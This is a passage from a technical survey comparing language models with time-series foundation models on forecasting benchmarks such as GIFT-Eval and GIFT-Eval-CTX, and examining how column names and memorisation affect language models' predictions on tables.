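Other teams got conflicting results from the same kind of test. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) found that random weights matched or beat pretrained ones in Time-LLM and in S2IP, a similar system. In *Context-Alignment* (2025), a new GPT-2 forecaster became less accurate as the team randomised more of its weights, until it did as poorly as OneFitsAll and S2IP. Pretrained weights may therefore help only in some designs.

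Tan and colleagues also shuffled the past values at random before forecasting. If the language model were responsible for tracking their order, shuffling should increase error more in the full systems than in the versions without it. The table gives the increases.

| System | Transformer data, full system | Transformer data, model deleted | Influenza, full system | Influenza, model deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
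| Time-LLM | 51.8% | 56.0% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| OneFitsAll | 62.1% | 58.6% | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| CALF | 50.5% | 56.2% | 113.0% | 118.0% |

The paper's introduction says shuffling caused no appreciable change in performance, but every error rose by at least half. The results support only the finding that the versions without a language model were often about as sensitive to order as the full systems. This is weak evidence about language models, because the trained layers have separate weights for different positions, so shuffling would harm those layers whether or not the language model tracked order. On the influenza data, shuffling hurt two of the three full systems clearly more than their reduced versions.

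Pretraining should matter most when data are scarce, so the team also trained the models on only 10% of each dataset. CALF did better without its language model in 12 of 14 cases. Time-LLM did better with its language model in 7 cases, worse in 6 and the same in 1. The 7 included both datasets of hourly electricity-transformer readings, where its squared error was about 10% lower with the language model.

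Together, these tests show that language pretraining was not the main source of accuracy in these three designs. They don't show whether the same holds for newer or larger language models, for training on many datasets at once, or for text that contains information missing from the series. Tan and colleagues recommend using language models for tasks that combine time series with text.

### Replies with more training data

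Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply most directly in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, arguing that earlier studies trained on one small dataset at a time and often used only some of the language model's layers. They trained a forecaster with a complete GPT-2 on 55 datasets together and reserved 7 more for testing. The whole collection has over 8 billion observations.

In one version, GPT-2 stayed frozen and the series entered through word embeddings, as in Time-LLM. Pretrained weights beat random ones on all 10 test sets from the training datasets and, by squared error, on all 7 held-out datasets. Random weights are a weak baseline here, since a frozen random network scrambles its input and nothing can repair it. By absolute error, the random network did worse than having no language model on every dataset. The frozen pretrained GPT-2 beat having no language model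 on 6 of the 10 test sets from the training datasets and on 6 of the 7 held-out datasets. It lost on electricity, traffic and two electrical-transformer datasets, all of which Tan and colleagues had also used.

In the other version, training updated GPT-2's weights, so a randomly initialized network could learn too. Pretrained weights still did better on 7 of 10 familiar datasets and 5 of 7 held-out ones. The table gives squared errors on the held-out datasets, using the paper's names for them.

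| Dataset | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.963 | 1.324 | 1.564 |
| Solar | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.311 |
| AQShunyi | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| CzenLan | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.337 |
| ZafNoo | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| NASDAQ | 0.749 | 0.793 | 1.023 |
| PEMS | 0.291 | 0.266 | 0.281 |

On the wind data, more than half of the improvement over using no language model came from pretraining. On NASDAQ, most of the improvement came from a larger trainable network. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained weights helped most when a series' statistical behaviour shifted over time.

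They also trained a router that sent each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. When GPT-2 had frozen pretrained weights, the router sent only 14% of patches through it on the electricity data, but 65% to 84% on the held-out datasets. When GPT-2 had random weights, the share on the held-out datasets fell to between 14% and 26%. The share of patches sent through GPT-2 is an imperfect guide to whether it improves accuracy. On ZafNoo, the router sent 78% of patches through the frozen GPT-2, yet the version without a language model had a lower error.

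This is the strongest evidence that language pretraining can help a backbone forecaster, but it doesn't show how much pretraining helps when the model sees only past values. Every input included text naming the dataset and describing its background and statistics. A pretrained model can use this text from the start, whereas a randomly initialized one has to learn what the words mean. Leaving the text out made the forecasts noticeably worse, especially on held-out datasets, so some of the benefit of pretraining may come from reading the prompt. Replacing GPT-2 with the stronger Qwen-3 did not reliably improve the forecasts.

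Two other studies trained language models directly on series, without a description. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) used T5 models with 60 to 770 million parameters and three ways of encoding the values. In every setting, the pretrained models finished with a lower validation loss than the randomly initialized ones, which stopped improving early. The pretrained models were still improving when training ended.

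The model with better language ability did not transfer better. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, did worse than the original throughout, and worse than random weights for the first 6 million training tokens.

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the T5 study, reports a similar comparison using Qwen3-0.6B. The randomly initialized model needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to reach the same error. Even with only its input and output layers trained, the pretrained network reached a given error 2.3 times faster than a random network with every weight trainable. But the random models eventually became competitive.

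Their measurements suggest that the pretrained model had a head start because learning from one series also helped it with the others. At each training step, every series pulls the weights in some direction. These directions were similar from the first step in the pretrained model, but only after 64 to 256 steps in the random model.

They also looked for useful structure in the model before any training on time series. They ran Wikipedia passages through the frozen model and fitted a single linear map from the hidden state at each token to a number, turning each passage into a curve. They then matched each of 1,920 such curves to its closest real series. The matches included 686 different series, compared with 54 when the model had random weights. To forecast a real series, they picked the passage whose curve best fitted the first half of the series and used the rest of that curve as the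 forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, against 2.27 for repeating the last value, but the method beat this weak baseline on only 37% of series.

The T5 and Qwen studies disagree about whether more training closes the gap. Language pretraining mainly saves training time if the gap closes, but also improves the final forecast if it doesn't. Riachi and colleagues add that the benefit might come from more training data rather than from anything particular to language. Pretraining on an equal amount of non-language data would test this.

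*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls the ablation evidence mixed. According to the survey, a decisive comparison would hold the datasets, horizons, data splits, preprocessing, tuning budgets and random seeds fixed, and report the uncertainty in the difference. The studies above differ in most of these respects.

### Prompt content and model size

Text in the prompt is useful only if the language model can extract something relevant from it. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) replaced prompts with random text and found that forecast error changed little in most cases. On one hourly electricity-transformer dataset, the squared error rose from 0.377 to 0.384 at a horizon of 96 steps, but from 0.447 to 0.506 at 336 steps.

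Michaelsson and Nguyen suspected that such prompts were too generic and the language models too small. They trained their bike-rental forecaster with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and four kinds of text. The table gives squared errors.

| Text supplied with the series | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3720 | 0.4333 |
| Fixed description of the dataset | 0.3728 | 0.4162 |
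| Dates, weekdays and hours of the window | 0.3661 | 0.3562 |
| Dates, weekdays and hours of a different window | 0.3785 | 0.4235 |

Without text, the larger model was significantly worse than the smaller one, so scale alone did not help. Correct calendar text lowered the larger model's error by 18%. Shuffling that text between windows removed most of the gain, so the model must have used the text's content. For the smaller model, no difference between kinds of text was statistically significant.

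PatchTST scored 0.3805, not significantly worse than the best language-model version. On forecasts that included a holiday or other notable date, the language model's error was 18.4% lower than PatchTST's, though it did worse on two of the seven dates. PatchTST received no dates, so this advantage may come from the calendar information rather than language pretraining. Giving PatchTST the weekday and a holiday marker as extra numerical inputs would test that. The thesis also does not test a version with random weights, and its main experiment covers one dataset with one training run per setting.

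### OpenTSLM and TeeMoE

OpenTSLM is a family of models that connect time series to a language model, mainly to answer questions about the series. Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026) extend it to forecasting in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*. They keep Qwen3.6-27B frozen and train three low-rank adapters. One corrects forecasts made by other models, another writes forecasts as text, and the third answers questions about series. A small controller sets the mix of adapters for each request.

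In September 2026, TeeMoE ranked third on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, and third on Context is Key, in which the forecast depends on accompanying text. It came first on TimeSeriesExam, a set of 746 questions about time series, with 78.6% correct, about four questions ahead of the next system. Qwen without adapters already answered 74.9% correctly, so most of that ability predates the training on time series.

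The GIFT-Eval result needs a different reading, because TeeMoE did not forecast those series on its own. Thirteen time-series models made the forecasts, and a separate program combined them into an ensemble. Qwen received a numerical summary of these forecasts as vectors, and a trained output layer turned the result into a correction $d$ for each future step. The system then moved every quantile of the ensemble's forecast at that step by

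$$g\times s\times d .$$

The correction $d$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and $s$ converts it to the units of the series. The factor $g$, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction when the thirteen models disagree. Because all quantiles at a step move by the same amount, the correction can't change the width of the forecast interval.

The ensemble alone had a mean rank of 20.660 among the benchmark's entries, and the correction improved it to 19.990. Without the correction, the system would have placed fifth at best instead of third. On GIFT-Eval, Chen and colleagues did not run the adapter that writes its own forecasts, because they projected that it would take more than 1,000 GPU-hours. The ranking therefore gives no evidence of how well Qwen forecasts from past values.

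No ablation in the paper isolates the effect of language pretraining. Chen and colleagues compare individual adapters, different ways of mixing them, joint training and several ensembles, but they never test Qwen with random weights or remove it. The layers that encode the thirteen forecasts and output the correction are also trained, and they might achieve the same small improvement without Qwen. The team could test this by connecting those layers directly, or through a small new transformer, and training them on the same 4,096 examples.

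## Models trained on time series, and how language models compare with them

TeeMoE's rank on GIFT-Eval came mainly from thirteen forecasters trained on time series. Many time-series foundation models use the same kind of transformer layers as a language model, but they take in numbers directly and are trained on time series instead of text. In a direct comparison from October 2026, four of them forecast better from past values than two large general-purpose language models did.

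### How a foundation model forecasts

TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters. As Jain and Sen explain in *TimesFM-3* (2026), it forecasts as follows.

1. Normalise each series, cut the history into patches of 32 values and convert each patch into one vector, much as a backbone forecaster does.
2. Add a placeholder vector for each patch of the horizon.
3. Pass all the vectors through the transformer, where attention along each series alternates with attention across related series at the same time step.
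4. Output nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and convert them back to the original units.

The original Chronos is closer to a language model, since it sorts values into bins, treats the bins as tokens and trains with cross-entropy. Most newer models use patches, which represent a series far more compactly. Unlike LLMTime, TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole horizon at once, so it never builds on its own earlier forecasts.

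To learn this, TimesFM-3 trains on series in which some runs of patches are hidden. *Timestral* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, points out that if training hides patch 2 so that the model must forecast patch 3 from patches 0 and 1, patch 2 is also missing from the history for every later forecast in that series. Timestral instead gives each patch two tokens during training, one with the observed values and a blank one where the model makes its forecast. Blank tokens can attend to earlier observed tokens, but observed tokens can't attend to blank ones, so the whole history stays available. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in training. The finished model forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass, and for longer horizons it uses its own median forecasts as input.

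### What the data and the objective explain

Time series models don't seem to need a specialised architecture. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes PatchTST-FM, a generic transformer with no changes to its attention mechanism for time series. It matched or beat the leading specialised models on two benchmarks, using patches, normalisation, quantile outputs and a carefully documented training recipe.

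*Timestral* explains the role of the training data in Bayesian terms. Suppose an unknown process $f$ generated the history $y_{1:t}$. The ideal forecast for the next $H$ steps averages over all processes that could have done so:

$$p(y_{t+1:t+H}\mid y_{1:t})=\int p(y_{t+1:t+H}\mid y_{1:t},f)\,p(f\mid y_{1:t})\,df .$$

The weight $p(f\mid y_{1:t})$ depends on how well $f$ fits the history and how common such processes are in the training data. The formula resembles the Solomonoff mixture, except that the weights come from the training data instead of program length. Many recent foundation models train with the quantile loss, for which the best possible outputs are the quantiles of this distribution at each step.

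If three quarters of the training series that begin 10, 20, 12, 22, 14, 24 continue to 16 and the rest drop back to 10, the best median forecast is 16. If the proportions are reversed, the best median forecast is 10, although the history is the same. Training data with too much random variation also make the forecast intervals too wide for regular series, and data with too little make the model overconfident.

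Developers can therefore shape a forecaster by designing artificial series. The share of such series in training has generally grown.

| Model | Synthetic share of training data |
|---|---|
| Chronos (2024) | 10% |
| TimesFM (2024) | 20% |
| TiRex (2025) | About a third |
| Toto 2.0 (2026) | 57.5% of pretraining |
| Timestral (2026) | All of pretraining, with real series added afterwards |

A version of Chronos-2 trained without any real series was only slightly worse than the full model. Time series foundation models evidently don't need to train on real electricity or sales data to forecast well. They can learn most of what they need by practicing on series with trends, cycles and noise, and ordinary text contains few such series.

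The training loss probably matters too, since the quantile loss is lower for forecasts closer to the true value and cross-entropy doesn't account for distance. But the original Chronos was trained with cross-entropy and was still the most accurate transformer on Zhang and Gilpin's chaotic systems. That suggests the data matter more than the loss, although language models and time-series foundation models also differ in size and in how they represent numbers. A cleaner test would be to train one transformer twice on the same series, once in digits with cross-entropy and once in patches with the quantile loss.

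### GIFT-Eval standings

The 2024 version of *GIFT-Eval* used 28 datasets from seven domains, with 144,000 series and 157 million observations. The benchmark divides each method's error by the seasonal naive forecast's error and takes the geometric mean over 97 tasks, so a score of 0.67 means about a third less error than the seasonal naive forecast. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) gives these scores for single models in September 2026.

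| Model | Developer | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| PatchTST-FM | IBM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 |

A model's size hardly predicts its rank here. TiRex-2 almost matches a version of Toto 2.0 that is 30 times larger. *Timer-S1*, at the upper end in size, has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 0.75 billion of them for each token.

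On 15 October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reported that the largest Timestral model, with 209 million parameters, ranked first among 83 comparable entries. A blog post by slabb, *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE* (2026), reported the size of the lead and also tested the model on Paris weather. Given one summer of history, the model was less accurate than simply repeating the previous day's values, but given three years it beat every simple baseline by about a third. The test covered only one location, but the amount of history made a far larger difference there than the 0.003 lead.

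Single models no longer lead the full leaderboard, which ranks methods by their average position across tasks. On 25 September, Chen and colleagues recorded ensembles and agents in the top places, with TimesFM-3 15th and Chronos-2 46th. The label "agent" doesn't always mean that a language model made decisions. *RacineCast-1*, which led in July, is labeled agentic but is a fixed weighted average of four public forecasters. By late October the leaderboard had 153 entries, and an IBM ensemble with a MASE of 0.683 ranked only 39th, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026).

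Averages also hide differences between tasks. On *fev-bench*, TimesFM-3 has a higher skill score than t0-beta (48.7% versus 46.7%), but t0-beta did better on 25 of the 100 tasks.

Hyndman (2026), one of the two statisticians who proposed MASE, is more sceptical in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*. Hyndman accepts that foundation models make forecasts easier to produce, but not that forecasts have become more accurate in general, and objects that papers often compare the models with badly tuned statistical methods, or with none. Hyndman's main evidence is a 2024 critique that predates every model in the September table, but the advice to check how well a study tuned its baselines still applies.

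### Language models on the same series

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and foundation models on the same 10,000 windows from 20 GIFT-Eval datasets. Each window contains a history and the future that followed it. Short horizons run from 30 to 60 steps, medium ones from 480 to 600 and long ones from 720 to 900. The table gives MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast for methods that received only past values.

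| Method | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

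Every time-series foundation model beat both language models at every horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol had 15% less error than seasonal naive at short horizons but more at longer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was barely better than seasonal naive at short horizons and much worse at longer ones.

Part of the failure at longer horizons comes from miscounting. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the requested number of values in about 40% of medium and long forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1% to 2%. The researchers cut off forecasts that were too long and padded those that were too short. A model that miscounts may also put daily peaks at the wrong hours, which would add to the error even before any cutting or padding. Miscounting can't explain the gap at short horizons, where almost every answer had the right length and GPT-5.6 Sol still had 11% more error than the weakest foundation model.

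Liu and colleagues prompted each language model to analyse the trend, seasonality, level and noise, then return only a list of numbers. The prompt contained the past values and the horizon, but no dates, units or series name. They set reasoning effort to medium, allowed up to 16,000 output tokens and gave the models no tools. These settings may understate what the models can do. More reasoning might help, as might taking the median of several answers, as LLMTime does. The foundation models' forecasts were medians. Both language models date from mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

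The selection of windows favours the language models. The team kept a window only if every leading foundation model it tried had an average error of at least 10% of the range of the future values. If the future ran from 20 to 60, for example, each of those models had to be off by at least 4 on average. This filter removed the windows that foundation models forecast best, but the team did not filter windows by how well language models forecast them. On a random sample of windows, the foundation models' advantage would probably be larger. TimesFM-3 scored 0.667 on the whole of GIFT-Eval and 0.780 here, which is consistent with this, although the two task sets also differ in other ways.

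### Adding information taken from the future

GIFT-Eval-CTX mainly tests whether a system can turn known facts about the future into numbers. Liu and colleagues gave AI agents the true future values and had them write these facts as a structured description, which ordinary code then checked. The "macro" part gives the trend, seasonal pattern, minimum and maximum over the whole horizon. The "micro" part lists local events, such as a spike or a lasting change in level, with the start, end and size of each.

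With this description, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score improved from 0.953 to 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.109 to 0.781. But the prompt gave the exact range of the future values in the original units, and the agents looked for events where the foundation models had made large errors, so the description supplies much of what those models got wrong. Because the foundation models didn't receive it, the scores don't show that a language model with context forecasts better than they do.

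| Method, with the description | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

Even with this help, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than seasonal naive at medium and long horizons. The benefit also depended on the kind of event. Given only the local events, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its error by two thirds (from 0.890 to 0.294) on windows with a lasting change in level, where it can copy the new level from the description. On windows with a change in the seasonal pattern, which requires consistent adjustments over many cycles, its error fell only from 0.975 to 0.914, and its forecasts got worse at long horizons.

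Most of the improvement fell inside the intervals that the events described, where GPT-5.6 Sol's error dropped from 1.011 to 0.496. Elsewhere its error dropped from 0.890 to 0.802, so knowing about an event also helped somewhat with the values around it.

MoiraiAgent, which had the best score, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a tool for running code and access to Moirai-2, a foundation model trained on 36 million series (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, *Moirai 2.0*, 2025). The agent gets a forecast from Moirai-2, then writes code to edit it according to the description, in at most ten steps. It always returned the right number of values and reproduced all the stated event sizes in 92.7% of windows, compared with 81.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the numbers itself. Its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol with the same description grew from 4.6% at short horizons to 22.9% at long ones.

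Most of the agent's skill with past values comes from Moirai-2. Without the description, the benchmark assigns MoiraiAgent the same score as Moirai-2, 0.782. A useful control would be a fixed program that shifts and rescales Moirai-2's forecast to match the range and events stated in the description, which is already machine-readable. Comparing the agent with this program would show how much the language model's judgement adds.

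A lower MASE also doesn't guarantee a more realistic forecast. In one example, the agent's edits reduced the MASE from 0.389 to 0.224 but replaced natural fluctuations with long flat stretches. In another, the edits preserved a daily cycle that Moirai-2 had flattened, and the MASE rose from 0.933 to 1.052.

### Cost per forecast

Mistral reports that Timestral forecasts one day of 15-minute readings (96 values) from the previous three weeks (2,016 values) in 10 to 140 milliseconds, depending on the model's size. These times are for an ordinary server processor using eight threads.

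Chen and colleagues considered running four language models adapted to time series, the smallest with one billion parameters, on GIFT-Eval. They projected that each would take more than 1,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. That averages more than 9.7 seconds for each of the benchmark's 371,330 windows, about 70 times as long as the largest Timestral takes on much cheaper hardware. The comparison is rough because the windows vary in length.

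Most of the difference comes from model size and the number of tokens. A long GIFT-Eval-CTX window with a 720-step horizon has up to 2,160 past values. If each value takes four tokens (three digits and a comma), a language model reads 8,640 tokens and writes 2,880, plus any reasoning. A model that uses patches of 32 values needs only 68 vectors for the history and 23 for the forecast. MoiraiAgent runs Moirai-2 and several rounds of code in addition to a large language model. That much computation is hard to justify when there is no information about the future to add.

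### Simple patterns that foundation models miss

Models with good average scores can still fail on very simple series. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SimpleTimeBench from 28 simple processes, including straight lines, waves, exponential growth and pure noise. Each series has 208 past values and 48 to forecast. They tested Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai and found three common weaknesses.

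All three models tended to err towards the historical mean. On trends and cycles, Chronos-2 did so at 69% of steps and Moirai at 80%, compared with 50% for an unbiased forecaster. This measure doesn't account for the size of the error. On straight lines, Chronos-2 erred towards the mean 98% of the time, but its error was only about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean.

Chronos-2 made larger errors on exponential growth. The true values changed 1.9 times as much from step to step as its forecasts did. Its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last observed value, so its forecasts captured some of the growth but underestimated it. Fine-tuning on exponential series improved several measures by more than half, which suggests that normalisation doesn't prevent the model from learning such growth.

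The most serious weakness is in using covariates, other variables that help to predict the target. In one test, the covariate was a copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 values were the values to forecast. On random walks, which no one can forecast from their own past, the covariate reduced Chronos-2's error relative to the last-value forecast only from 1.02 to 0.98. A model that used the covariate properly would have had an error close to zero.

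When the covariate instead contained the target's future values at the same time steps, Chronos-2 forecast almost perfectly. It can therefore copy between series but has trouble when one lags behind the other, possibly because its attention across series connects only patches at the same position in time. Using a lagged series also requires moving information along the time axis. Fine-tuning reduced the errors by 17% to 24% on the noise and random processes, so the architecture allows some use of a lagged covariate, but fine-tuning on all 28 processes together helped only marginally. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but acknowledge that longer training or a different method might help.

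The same weakness appeared on real data. Water levels at one point on the Delaware River follow those 100 miles upstream with a lag of about 14 hours. Adding the upstream readings improved the MASE of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, from 8.82 to 6.69, but that of Chronos-2 only from 7.16 to 6.74. The final scores were nearly equal, however, and only DLinear had trained on data from this river. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues also found that Chronos-2 captured simple relationships less well than another pretrained forecaster.

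TimesFM-3 wasn't tested in SimpleTimeBench, but it failed badly on another simple shape. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated a series that grows and then levels off near 200. Given 200 past values, ending after the series had flattened, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 within 48 steps.

| Forecaster | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.11 |
| Automatically tuned ARIMA | 2.51 |
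| Chronos-2 | 5.30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 12.22 |

The experiment does not identify the cause, but *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) offers a plausible one after inspecting the training data of two foundation models. Almost half of the datasets probably contain daily or weekly cycles, and the published examples of synthetic series are mostly cyclical too. If most rising series in the training data later fall, the Bayesian account predicts this kind of mistake.

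Language models might do better on some of these shapes, because GPT-4 continued noise-free functions well. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not include any language models, but their series are public and short enough to write out as digits, so the comparison would be easy to run.

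## Tables whose columns carry no meaning

Each row of a table describes one case, such as a person, and the usual task is to predict one column from the others. Unlike a time series, a table has no trend or cycle to continue, so a model has to work out how the columns relate. Column names indicate what the numbers represent, roughly as a description does for a time series, and a researcher can remove them without changing the numbers.

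### Turning a row into text

*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) compared nine ways of writing a table row as text for a language model, and a plain template worked best when labelled rows were scarce. In its census example, the template writes a person's age, education and capital gain in dollars as "The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594.", followed by the question of whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars.

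The program reads the probabilities the model gives the answers "Yes" and "No" and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives "Yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.28, the predicted probability of a high income is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. TabLLM fine-tunes the model on any available labelled rows, whereas later studies mostly put them in the prompt.

Without meaningful column names, the same row might become "x1 is 42, x2 is 3, x3 is 594. Is y 0 or 1?" The model can no longer use the facts that a master's degree tends to raise income or that capital gains usually go to people with money to invest. Nothing in the prompt shows that y is about income, so without labelled rows the model can only guess. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, never use the names, so removing them makes no difference.

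Hegselmann and colleagues used T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares T0 with XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, and TabPFN, a network trained on artificial tables.

| Dataset | Method | 0 labelled rows | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
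|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | TabLLM | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| California housing | TabLLM | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

On the census data, the language model's general knowledge helped it about as much as 128 labelled rows helped XGBoost. It helped very little on the housing data, where every column is a number.

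### Missing and misleading names

The team also removed the column names, attached them to the wrong columns, or scrambled the values within each column by a fixed rule, so that "Master" might always become "Preschool". These are the AUCs for predicting whether a bank's customers accept an offer.

| Text of each row | 0 labelled rows | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names and values | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
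| Values only | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Names on the wrong columns | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Scrambled values | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Scrambled values did the most harm. Without training, they pushed the model below chance, presumably because it applied sound knowledge to false values. Averaged over nine datasets, misplaced column names made a difference only with 16 or fewer labelled rows. With 256 rows, every version performed close to the best one.

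*Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that the values-only version doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because it also removes the template around them. Neutral labels such as "feature_001" avoid this problem. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) used numbered columns and classes on six newer datasets. Accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 20 percentage points.

In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), language models predicted numbers from five examples. Their percentage error was 5.5 points lower with correct variable names than with shuffled ones, and 9.0 points lower than with names from another field.

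Names seem to matter much less when software fits a model to plenty of data. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped build simple classifiers from 250 labelled rows. Hiding all names raised the error by only 1.1 points on average over eight datasets, though it lowered the error on two of them.

### Memorised tables

A column name can also help because it lets the model recognise a dataset from its training data. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) describes four tests for this. The model must continue a file from its first rows, continue it from a random position, supply one unusual value in a row, or supply only the first token of the next row. Measurements contain random variation, so a model can reproduce them consistently only if it has seen them.

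GPT-4 could generate all of Iris and Wine, two small datasets common in textbooks. It also reproduced the opening rows of the Adult census data and California housing, but showed no sign in the tests of having memorised other rows. Passing such a test is strong evidence of memorisation, but failing is only weak evidence against it, because the prompt may not elicit everything the model has memorised. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) calls these tests too coarse and replaces them with multiple-choice questions about altered versions of a dataset.

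Bordt and colleagues then measured how memorisation affects accuracy. They put 20 labelled rows in the prompt and presented each dataset in four forms. The first is the original. The second changes a few irrelevant digits and disguises identifiers, such as passengers' names. The third rewords the column names and rounds the values. The last calls the columns X1, X2 and so on, and rescales the numbers. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

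| Dataset | Signs of memorisation | Original | Digits changed | Reworded | X1, X2, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Yes | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Wine | Yes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Adult | First rows | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ACS Income | None | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ICU | None | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO | None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

On the Titanic dataset, GPT-4 far outperformed logistic regression (0.79), but it was barely ahead once the researchers altered the passenger records to make them harder to recognise. The same changes made no difference on datasets without signs of memorisation. On those datasets, removing the column names and natural units lowered GPT-4's score by 9 to 20 points. There was no such drop on one further dataset, which describes a fictional spaceship and has invented column names. This fits the idea that the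 model was using real-world knowledge on the others.

The "new" datasets were not freely available before 2022, but this version of GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, so the dates don't rule out memorisation. The evidence against it is that GPT-4 failed the memorisation tests on these datasets.

Training a language model on tables doesn't remove the problem. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-evaluated one such model, Tabula-8B, on 165 datasets. On ordinary classification, its median gain over always choosing the most common class was close to zero. They also found that some of its best results were on datasets whose test rows were all in the training data.

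### Regression from examples in the prompt

Generating data from artificial functions avoids the problem of models having memorised the rows, and the inputs have no meaning for a model to exploit. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave each of twelve language models 50 examples, with the columns labelled only "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output", and asked for the output of a 51st. They repeated this with 100 random datasets per function.

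One task was a linear function of three inputs, two of which had no effect. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, close to linear regression's 0.12. GPT-4's error was 2.26, gradient boosting's was 2.58 and a random forest's was 5.32. On a new function that the team designed,

$$y=x+10\sin\frac{5\pi x}{100}+10\cos\frac{6\pi x}{100},$$

eight of the ten best methods were language models.

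Claude 3 Opus also beat every method except polynomial regression on Friedman #2, a standard test function:

$$y=\sqrt{x_1^2+\Big(x_2x_3-\frac{1}{x_2x_4}\Big)^2}.$$

This function is easier than it looks because its output is mostly $x_2x_3$, the product of two inputs. Over the ranges used, the fraction is always below 0.01, and $x_2x_3$ is usually much larger than $x_1$.

The results are good evidence that language models can learn a numerical relation from a prompt, but weaker evidence that they rival standard methods. Vacareanu and colleagues left the competing methods at their default settings. A random forest of decision trees predicts in steps, so with 50 examples it approximates a sloping line badly, and beating it on a linear function is weak evidence of skill. The language models did poorly when the outputs came from randomly initialised neural networks, which no short formula describes,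 though they generally still beat simple guesses such as the average.

### More columns, worse predictions

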